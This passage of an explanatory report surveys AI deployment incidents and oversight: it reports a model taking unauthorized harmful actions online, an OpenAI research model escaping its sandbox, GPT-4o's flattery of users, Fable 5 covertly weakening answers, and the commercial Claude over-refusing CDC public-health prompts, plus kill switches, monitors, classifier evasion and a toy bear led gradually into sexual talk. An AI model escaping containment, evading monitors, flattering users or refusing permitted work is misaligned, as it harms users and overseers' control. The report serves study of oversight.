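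The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger clues that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might be real, but no less likely to continue. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that it was on the live internet. Even a complete log of a model's stated reasons evidently does not fully record why it acted, so reviewers need to examine its actions separately.

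Anthropic ran these tests on its own systems. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. Under the agreement, METR has access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, with an option to extend.

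### What faster intervention costs

A classifier that blocks actions has to intervene before the outcome of a run is known, so it will stop some harmless runs. An interrupted test may have to start again. Anthropic also had to modify the classifier for use in training, to avoid rewarding the model for learning to evade it.

Installing these controls took time away from research. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of this work had resumed by the end of August, though some training environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

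Manual review can also fail. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer. More alerts will not help much if reviewers have learned to expect false alarms.

In October Anthropic extended its suspension of live internet access to all internal evaluations, until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. In tests, its new detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported cases. This is encouraging, but success on cases the tools' makers already know about is a poor guide to performance on new ones.

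Cutting off the internet prevents a model from sending another false tip, but it also makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models through it 150 times each. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so the experiment can't show how often they would do the same on the real internet.

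OpenAI had a different problem in September, when a run continued after monitoring had flagged it. An internal research model had found a gap in its sandbox, the isolated environment for training, and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

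On 9 November, OpenAI announced a system for stopping such runs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the mechanism. Each job receives an identification code, which it must send with every request for model output. The software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone cancels that permission, the job can get no more output, even if its own code ignores the order to stop. The delay arises because the system stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests.

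If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests. This is the safer choice, but a fault in one service could stop research across the company. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards for research environments has already caused great cost and delay.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. They don't include the time a monitor takes to notice a problem or a person takes to decide what to do. In the September case, Control Room could have replaced the failed automatic stop, but a reviewer who was unsure whether to use it could still have let the run continue. OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms. Control Room also can't undo what a model did before the order arrived. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*,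 published on 18 November, therefore prioritizes containment in sandboxes during research and adds close monitoring once staff begin using a model.

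## Faulty updates to GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

A provider that runs its own service can change a model for every user within a day or two. Such a change can repair a safeguard or break something for all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both released faulty changes in 2025 and later published accounts of what went wrong.

A product such as ChatGPT or Claude has several parts, and a provider can alter its behaviour by changing any of them:

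- Weights: the provider trains the model further and replaces the old parameters. This can affect tone, knowledge and refusals all at once.
- Instructions: the provider edits the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before each conversation.
- Classifiers: the provider changes which requests its filters block or send elsewhere.
- Serving software: the provider changes the programs that choose a server for each request and pick each word from the probabilities the model calculates.

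None of these changes requires a new product name.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

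OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them on things like accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model more likely to agree with users.

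The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes.

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Its offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, so a model that flattered ordinary users could pass them. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, and the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk with each new model at length, thought this one's behaviour felt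 slightly off. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

The A/B test was not fully independent of training, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned in training to win approval by flattery could also do well in the test.

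OpenAI therefore had to weigh encouraging numbers against a few testers' unease. It relied on the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the GPT-4o update finished rolling out, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that the model was misbehaving. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

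OpenAI then promised to treat deception, hallucination (made-up facts), unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results look good and the only contrary evidence is testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned early trials for volunteers. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

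OpenAI's promise about blocking releases matters most because, under such a rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped this update. But OpenAI doesn't say how strong those doubts must be, and experienced testers probably find something slightly off in many versions.

### Three faults in the software that served Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each type needs its own optimisations. In early August 2025, users began to complain of worse answers. The complaints at first looked like normal variation, and Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when they had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the serving software.

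| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August; fix began on 4 September and reached all servers by 16 September | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Stray words and characters in answers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for the Opus models; 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Not given |
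| Errors in choosing the next word | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both); withdrawn on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not given |

The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for long inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more of them there.

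More people had trouble than the percentages suggest. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a person who sends 50 requests has about a one-in-three chance of having at least one misrouted, if the errors are random. In practice the errors clustered, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too. Some users were therefore affected much more than the average suggests.

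The faults had little effect on customers who used Claude through a cloud company. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect these platforms.

A misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips caused the stray characters by occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. A reply to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

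The third fault was the hardest to find. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. On Google's chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find those candidates, and it sometimes returned completely wrong results. A December 2024 patch for a related problem had unintentionally hidden this flaw. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one attempt and fail on the next, depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

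### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group. These checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If it writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it, a test of only the finished program will still pass.

The tests were also too noisy to detect a small fault. Even if every misrouted request in early August had produced a wrong answer, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have lowered a test score by only 0.8 percentage points. On a 500-question test where a model usually scores 80%, chance typically moves the score by nearly 2 points. Anthropic also wasn't testing its live systems continuously, and a test run on a server that is working correctly can't show that customers' requests are going to a different server.

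User reports contained the evidence, but they described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

Anthropic's privacy controls made the faults harder to diagnose. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the failed answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much delay this caused, so a month's delay can't be attributed entirely to the controls, particularly as the company's tests had also missed the faults.

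Anthropic's investigators followed the 2025 espionage group's work in detail, so the company could evidently open conversations when it suspected serious misuse. Engineers looking for a software bug had narrower access, so keeping more logs would not have helped them much unless Anthropic had also let them read more. The company instead promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing of its live systems, and better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

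The postmortem describes worse answers and reports no failure of Anthropic's safeguards. A similar fault could still weaken a safeguard, because a refusal also consists of tokens that the serving software has to pick correctly.

### Another decline in 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes in the product built around the model:

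- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. It reversed this after 34 days.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude carried on without remembering why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed this after 15 days.
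- On 16 April, it added an instruction that capped most final answers at 100 words. Anthropic had tested the wording for weeks without finding a problem, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. It removed the instruction after four days.

At first, neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems. Many employees were not using the public version of Claude Code, and an unrelated display change hid the reasoning bug in most sessions. Anthropic said that users' reports and reproducible examples allowed it to find the causes.

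InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her stored session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing first. Anthropic did not confirm all of her analysis, but the symptoms broadly matched. A customer who keeps detailed records can evidently spot a decline that the provider's tests have missed.

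Detection does not seem to have improved much. Anthropic could immediately rule out its API and the software that runs the model as causes, which suggests that it was monitoring them better than in 2025. But the new faults were elsewhere, and Anthropic again depended on users to find them. It responded by requiring more staff to use the public version and by testing every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model.

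Disclosure alone did not solve the problem. Anthropic had explained the lower reasoning setting inside the product and later made the control more prominent, but most users kept the default.

### What a fixed model version protects against

Customers can avoid some unexpected changes by pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the provider redirects to newer versions. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic recommended exact versions for live products and aliases for experiments.

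According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights or configuration behind an exact model ID. It can still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks each word. Pinning an application to an exact ID therefore offered no protection against the 2025 faults.

Anthropic made a classifier change of this sort when Fable 5 returned from suspension on 1 July 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The weights stayed the same, but a programmer using the same model name could now get more refusals for ordinary work.

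Leaving classifiers out of the promise makes sense for safety, because a provider can then block a new attack for pinned customers too. But if the fix requires new weights, pinned customers keep the known fault until they switch. For example, if a company had pinned a model with GPT-4o's flattery, a rollback under the general product name would not have changed the version that company used.

Providers also retire pinned versions. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) reviewed the public terms and documentation of five providers and one hosting company. Their stated minimum notice before retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. OpenAI promised six months' notice in its documentation but gave three for a dated version of GPT-4.1. In October 2026, Google kept the name Gemini 3.7 Flash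 available but redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Facchini also tested whether that GPT-4.1 version had behaved consistently. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini asked the model how much to invest in a start-up, keeping the pitch the same but varying the founder's name and university. Each round had 5,400 requests, using the same prompts both times. The overall pattern of bias differed between the rounds (p = 0.005), a difference that would be unlikely if nothing had changed. The advantage for founders from elite universities seemed to shrink by about a fifth.

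No single bias changed clearly enough to pass the study's strictest test, so this is reasonable evidence of some change but weak evidence about any one bias. The outputs are also not enough to identify the cause. OpenAI might have altered the serving software or silently replaced the model, or the first round might not have reached the version that Facchini's program requested, since the program did not record which model answered.

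A customer can run similar checks on its own product. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that compare an updated model with the customer's safety and performance standards and block its adoption if it fails. This works well when the customer is deciding whether to move to a new version. If the provider changes a classifier or a server without changing the model's name, the change reaches the customer's users before the tests can run.

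### What outsiders can verify

Most providers announce new models but disclose less about changes to existing ones. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine providers. All nine gave models versioned names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin. Two listed which version each alias currently pointed to, and two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the alias "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in 19 months.

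None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence, and customers may learn more privately than the public documents show. The gap seems technically avoidable. Replicate, a hosting service, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the version is identical.

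Outsiders can also look for changes by testing a model repeatedly, and this has become cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that sends one token, requests one back and compares its probability with earlier results. The method detected changes as small as one step of additional training. It requires an API that returns token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them.

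A later method detects changes using only the model's output. It looks for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to give different answers, since a tiny change in the model can alter which one it gives. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test of the method on 131 services and reports that it costs a thirtieth as much as the best comparable method.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies that resell access to AI models supply the model they advertise. The researchers asked factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers tend to be consistent. Seven of 28 services gave answers that did not match those of the advertised model. Once the researchers had reference answers, one check of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

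Methods like these can alert a customer to a change, but they don't show whether it matters for the customer's product. They could also miss a change that affects only certain topics, because the test prompts might never trigger it.

### When another model answers for Fable 5

Anthropic built a safeguard with this property into Fable 5 at its launch on 9 June 2026. When the safeguard detected requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, it weakened the model's answers without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, which covers safety and testing, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers protested within hours and the company soon agreed to make the restriction visible.

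In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. That is a real security advantage, but users may rely on a deliberately poor answer when a refusal would have let them know to look elsewhere. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the same technique could make a model less honest or impartial on chosen subjects without changing its training.

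Anthropic now tells users of its apps when another model has answered. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the app normally sends it to a version of Opus. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer naming the model. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and they decide what to do.

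Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that in the API, by contrast, Fable 5 refuses a blocked request unless the customer has arranged for another model to take over, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The refusal arrives as a technically successful response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. With a fallback in place, the response names the model that answered and marks where it took over.

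Customers still have to read these details carefully to tell which model answered. For about an hour after a switch, the API may send later messages in the conversation directly to the fallback model. Those responses contain no handover marker, so the customer's software has to check the model name or the usage record. If Fable 5 stops partway through a streamed answer, the opening data will already have named Fable 5. Software that records the model's name only at the start will therefore wrongly attribute the whole answer to Fable 5.

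At launch, even professional testers had trouble telling which model had done each task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that evaluators had to search a separate log where Claude Code recorded switches. How they counted those answers could also change the results a lot. On a test of graduate-level science, the evaluation company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of about 93% when Opus 4.8 could answer the blocked questions, and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

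Someone using another company's product may not have access to such a log. Anthropic tells that company's software which model answered, but the user learns of the switch only if the company has built the product to show it.

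## A children's toy built on GPT-4o: safeguards inside a customer's product

A company that builds a product on a provider's model decides much of how the model behaves in that product. In 2025 the Singapore toymaker FoloToy was selling Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, although OpenAI doesn't permit children under 13 to use its models. That November the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had discussed sex at length with the group's researchers and told them where to find knives.

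### How the researchers tested the bear

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys but could test only three, because the fourth could not stay online long enough. The three were Kumma; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's model); and Miko 3, a small robot with wheels and a screen. Each of these three records a child's speech, sends it over the internet and speaks a reply composed by a language model.

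The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They asked about mature topics early in a conversation and again in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. They also looked at privacy, parental controls and how the toys reacted when a user wanted to stop playing.

In short conversations, all three toys usually avoided mature topics, though Kumma tended to give a little information first. When asked what cocaine was, Kumma called it a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun, an answer many parents would probably accept. It was less careful about objects and, when running on GPT-4o, told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. For knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a block on the countertop, and added that a child should ask an adult for help.

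The bear's best-known answer, a set of numbered steps for lighting a match, came from Mistral Large, a model made by the French company Mistral. FoloToy let users replace GPT-4o with another model through a web page, and the researchers had done so. Press coverage often attributed everything the bear said to OpenAI's model, but OpenAI's logs would not have contained the match conversation.

### What changed in longer conversations

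Kumma's behaviour on GPT-4o became much worse as conversations went on. In one, the researchers talked about the cartoon character Peppa Pig and innocent things to do on a date, then mentioned the word "kink". The bear explained the term, listed several sexual practices and asked which sounded most fun. In other conversations, lasting up to an hour, it gave more graphic detail and raised new sexual subjects itself, including role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children.

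OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer.

Murray and colleagues concede that a child would probably not ask these questions the way the researchers did. Notebookcheck's *ChuckyGPT AI teddy bear for toddlers gives dangerous answers OpenAI blocks it* mentions an unverified suggestion that someone had deliberately tried to jailbreak the bear, or trick the model into bypassing its safeguards. Approaching a forbidden subject gradually is a known way to do that, and the researchers were persistent in the most explicit conversation. But the exchanges they published consist of plain questions, and a children's toy should be able to withstand some persistence.

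The toys sometimes gave different answers to the same question, and the researchers present their results only as a sample. The tests therefore show that Kumma could fail badly, but not how often it did so with children.

The other two toys did better, and the differences are partly a matter of design:

| | Kumma | Grok | Miko 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-4o by default; users could choose others | Not disclosed; OpenAI and Perplexity may receive data | Not disclosed |
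| Age setting | None | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous objects | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Said where to find plastic bags; refused most other questions | Said where to find plastic bags and matches; refused most other questions |
| Mature topics in long conversations | Discussed sex in detail | Kept to clear limits | Retained too little of the conversation for a long discussion |
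| What parents could see | Nothing | Full transcripts | A summary of activities, with inaccurate times |

Miko 3 generally treated each question separately, though in a chat mode it could remember a few prompts at a time. This limited memory made it a duller companion, but it also prevented users from leading it step by step towards a forbidden subject. Grok could hold a longer conversation and still refused to discuss weapons, even in a game about Norse warriors. The researchers could not confirm which model Grok used. If it was also running on an OpenAI model, Curio's own instructions and filters probably account for much of the difference from Kumma, but the comparison is suggestive at best.

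### OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy

The report came out on 13 November 2025. The next day OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around* it then stopped selling all its products and began a company-wide safety audit.

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI had noticed the bear's behaviour before the report. In its fullest statement, in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI says that its rules against harming minors apply to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". It does not mention an earlier alert, a warning to FoloToy or an existing investigation. OpenAI might have had reasons to keep them private, but a company accused of lax oversight would also have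 good reason to mention them.

OpenAI knew before publication that PIRG was looking into toys, because the researchers had asked for its position on other companies using its models in products for children. OpenAI referred them to its usage policy, which requires customers to keep minors safe. It also said it gives customers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. The researchers could not establish whether customers had to use these tools or whether any toymaker used them.

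OpenAI acted within a day of PIRG publishing the conversations. Cutting off the customer worked well, but OpenAI apparently depended on outsiders to learn that it should do so. The sanction was blunt, but blocking individual end users would not have helped, because the fault was in the product and any child with a Kumma could have encountered it.

In March 2026 PIRG examined customer sign-up, an earlier point at which a provider could intervene. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

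Asking customers at sign-up what they planned to build was not much of a barrier. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* describes how PIRG built a chatbot that acted as a children's teddy bear on Anthropic's platform as well as on Google's and OpenAI's. The question still lets a provider later compare what a customer said it would build with the requests that arrive.

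### Back on sale, and the 2026 retest

FoloToy soon put the bear back on sale, saying it had added safeguards and better filters, according to Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*. It had also changed suppliers, at least for a time. According to AFP, FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The suspension had ended OpenAI's part in the problem but had not necessarily made the bear safer, and OpenAI could no longer see any of the bear's conversations while it ran on Coze.

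According to the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks when PIRG tried it again in December 2025. OpenAI had not disclosed the terms of the suspension, the article adds.

A larger test of seven toys followed in November 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. This is good evidence of improvement, since it had failed in long conversations before. FoloToy had changed its filters and, for some period, the model, so the result can't be credited to either change alone.

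The improvement may not extend to dangerous objects. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, a Vietnamese article, cites PIRG's Maryland branch as saying that all seven toys told testers where to find household hazards such as matches, knives, bleach or batteries. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* names only three toys with this problem and lists Kumma among those that had improved. Perhaps the remaining toys gave vaguer answers.

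A second toymaker, Alilo, received much the same public warning but, unlike the first, does not seem to have fixed the fault. Alilo sells a plastic rabbit for children as young as three, and it promised a rigorous review after PIRG's tests in 2025. A year later the toy again gave sexually explicit answers. Like GoLabs' AI Panda, which also failed, it became less reliable as the conversation continued.

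### What the provider can't tell from the text

Suppose someone says that the lights have gone out and asks where the matches might be. The model replies that people often keep them in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace, and that it is best to strike the match away from the body. This would be useful to an adult in a power cut, but a five-year-old alone in the kitchen could start a fire with it. A provider that receives only the question and the answer cannot tell whether the user is an adult or a child.

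The toy is better placed to detect that a user is a child, because it has a microphone and a child usually sounds like one. But the voice can be removed before anything reaches the provider. Curio sends recordings to a speech-to-text service, and Murray and colleagues presume that the companies behind Kumma's models receive written transcripts. If so, OpenAI received the child's words without the voice. Every child's words would have arrived through FoloToy's account, so OpenAI could not tell one child from another unless FoloToy attached safety identifiers.

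A toymaker can compensate for this by asking a parent for the child's age and including it with every request. It can also instruct the model to refuse certain subjects, run a second filter on each answer before the toy speaks, and choose which model to use. It also decides how much of the earlier conversation to send with each question, so it can start a new conversation every few minutes if long ones weaken the safeguards.

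FoloToy's bear, Kumma, had no age setting, and the company gave no age range for it. Parents could type in some background about their child, but in the tests this had no clear effect on what the bear said. FoloToy therefore seems to have made little use of its one advantage over OpenAI.

OpenAI could still see some signs of how its model was being used, however. Customers normally send their standing instructions with each request. If FoloToy instructed GPT-4o to speak as a cuddly bear, OpenAI received a strong hint about the audience every time a child pressed the toy's paw. FoloToy's name alone might have prompted someone to ask who the product was for. A provider could search its customers' instructions for words such as "toy" or "kindergarten" and apply stricter classifiers to those accounts. The search would also flag some harmless products, such as a novelist's writing tool with a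 teddy bear in the story, but a person could identify these fairly quickly.

This works only if customers are honest about their products. In November 2026, a coalition of more than 155 child-safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay asking them to suspend sales of chatbot toys. Daily Voice reports that the coalition had found over 50 such toys on Amazon's US site, many advertised for children as young as three while showing age settings of 16 to 18. A provider that relied on the stated age would treat these children as older teenagers.

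### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

Safeguards can also be too strict for a customer. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. An order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, attributes the refusals to the CDC's use of the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, a version for government customers.

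The order does not describe the refused prompts. The CDC investigates outbreaks, so its staff have ordinary reasons to ask how a pathogen spreads or what makes it more dangerous. The same question from an anonymous account might come from someone planning an attack. If the refused prompts were of this kind, the commercial safeguards worked as Anthropic had designed them but did not suit the CDC.

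When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The government later cited the incident as one reason it distrusted the company. The court found no evidence in the record that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the CDC was unhappy with the solution.

Kumma needed stricter limits than the general-purpose model came with, and the CDC needed looser ones. In both cases, the model lacked information about who was using it. A provider can't solve this by making its model more cautious for everyone, because limits that protect a child would also obstruct an epidemiologist's work.

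The CDC's problem was much easier to discover than Kumma's, because a scientist notices a refusal at once and has good reason to complain. A child who gets an unsuitable answer may just keep talking, and Kumma gave parents no transcript to check. User complaints will therefore tend to alert a provider to excessive refusals sooner than to excessive permissiveness, at least in children's products.

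### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

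The Act defines roles differently from everyday usage. A company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is that system's provider, so FoloToy would be the provider of a toy like Kumma. OpenAI would be the provider of a general-purpose model, with separate duties such as giving documentation to companies that build on it. A nursery that used the bear would be a deployer, but a family would not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

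If a chatting toy counted as high-risk, the toymaker would have to keep the logs it controlled for six months. In most homes, nobody else would have to keep logs under these articles, and OpenAI could still delete its abuse monitoring logs after 30 days. Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, which need not be a full transcript of everything a child says.

None of this is in force yet. The duties were due to apply from August 2026 to the sensitive uses the Act lists in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including toys. Amendments in 2026, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

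A toy that chats is high-risk under Article 6 of the EU AI Act only if it meets two conditions. Its AI system must be a safety component of the toy or itself be the product that toy law regulates, and EU toy law must require an outside body to assess the toy before sale. Manufacturers can generally assess their own toys if they follow recognised standards that cover all the relevant hazards.

It is debatable whether a toy's chatbot meets the first condition. The Act's definition of a safety component includes a part whose failure endangers people's health or safety. A regulator could reasonably say that this describes a chatbot that tells a small child how to light a match. A manufacturer could reply that the chatbot is there for entertainment and that the bear is just as safe to hold when the chatbot fails. Even if the regulator won that argument, the second condition would still exclude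 toys that need no outside assessment. Many toys with chatbots will therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, though this has to be decided for each toy.

Some toys could instead qualify as high-risk under Annex III, which includes systems that recognise emotions from biometric data, such as facial images. Miko's privacy policy says that its robots may collect information about a child's "emotional states" as part of their facial recognition. A robot that actually did this could be high-risk regardless of what toy law required.

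Murray and colleagues warn that the longer companies hold children's data, the more likely criminals are to get it. Curio keeps transcripts for 90 days and lets parents delete them sooner. A six-month minimum could double that retention period. Murray and colleagues could not find a published retention policy for FoloToy.

Six months of records would have been most useful after 13 November 2025, when FoloToy could have searched them for similar conversations and told the parents concerned. To find the fault earlier, the company would have had to review the logs while children were still using the bear, and Articles 19 and 26 set no timetable for such reviews.

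American lawmakers have begun to restrict the toys themselves. California has banned toys with built-in chatbots, and New York's legislature has passed a similar moratorium, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*. A federal bill would ban such toys nationwide.

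## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the move to customer-held logs

Many businesses want their AI provider to keep no record of what they send it, and zero data retention (ZDR) comes close to that. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR by default for its most capable models, arguing that it needed 30 days of stored prompts and outputs to detect serious misuse. Large customers objected. By late November, Anthropic was testing a system in which the customer stores the records and automated software searches them, and OpenAI was introducing a similar one.

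### Why businesses want zero data retention

Some of what employees type into a model is legally confidential. A law firm's prompt may contain privileged advice to a client, and a bank's may describe an unannounced merger. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many businesses operate under rules about who may see such material. They also told Anthropic that adding another supplier that holds sensitive data takes a lot of work, because they have to notify their own customers, change contracts and meet internal standards for storage and auditing.

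Stored text can also leak. Zero data retention (ZDR) reduces this risk, but customers have to trust the provider to delete what it promised to. Abdullahi mentions in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that researchers recently found some AI services had exposed prompts or sent them through undisclosed third parties. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (individual model connections) from its list of services eligible for ZDR.

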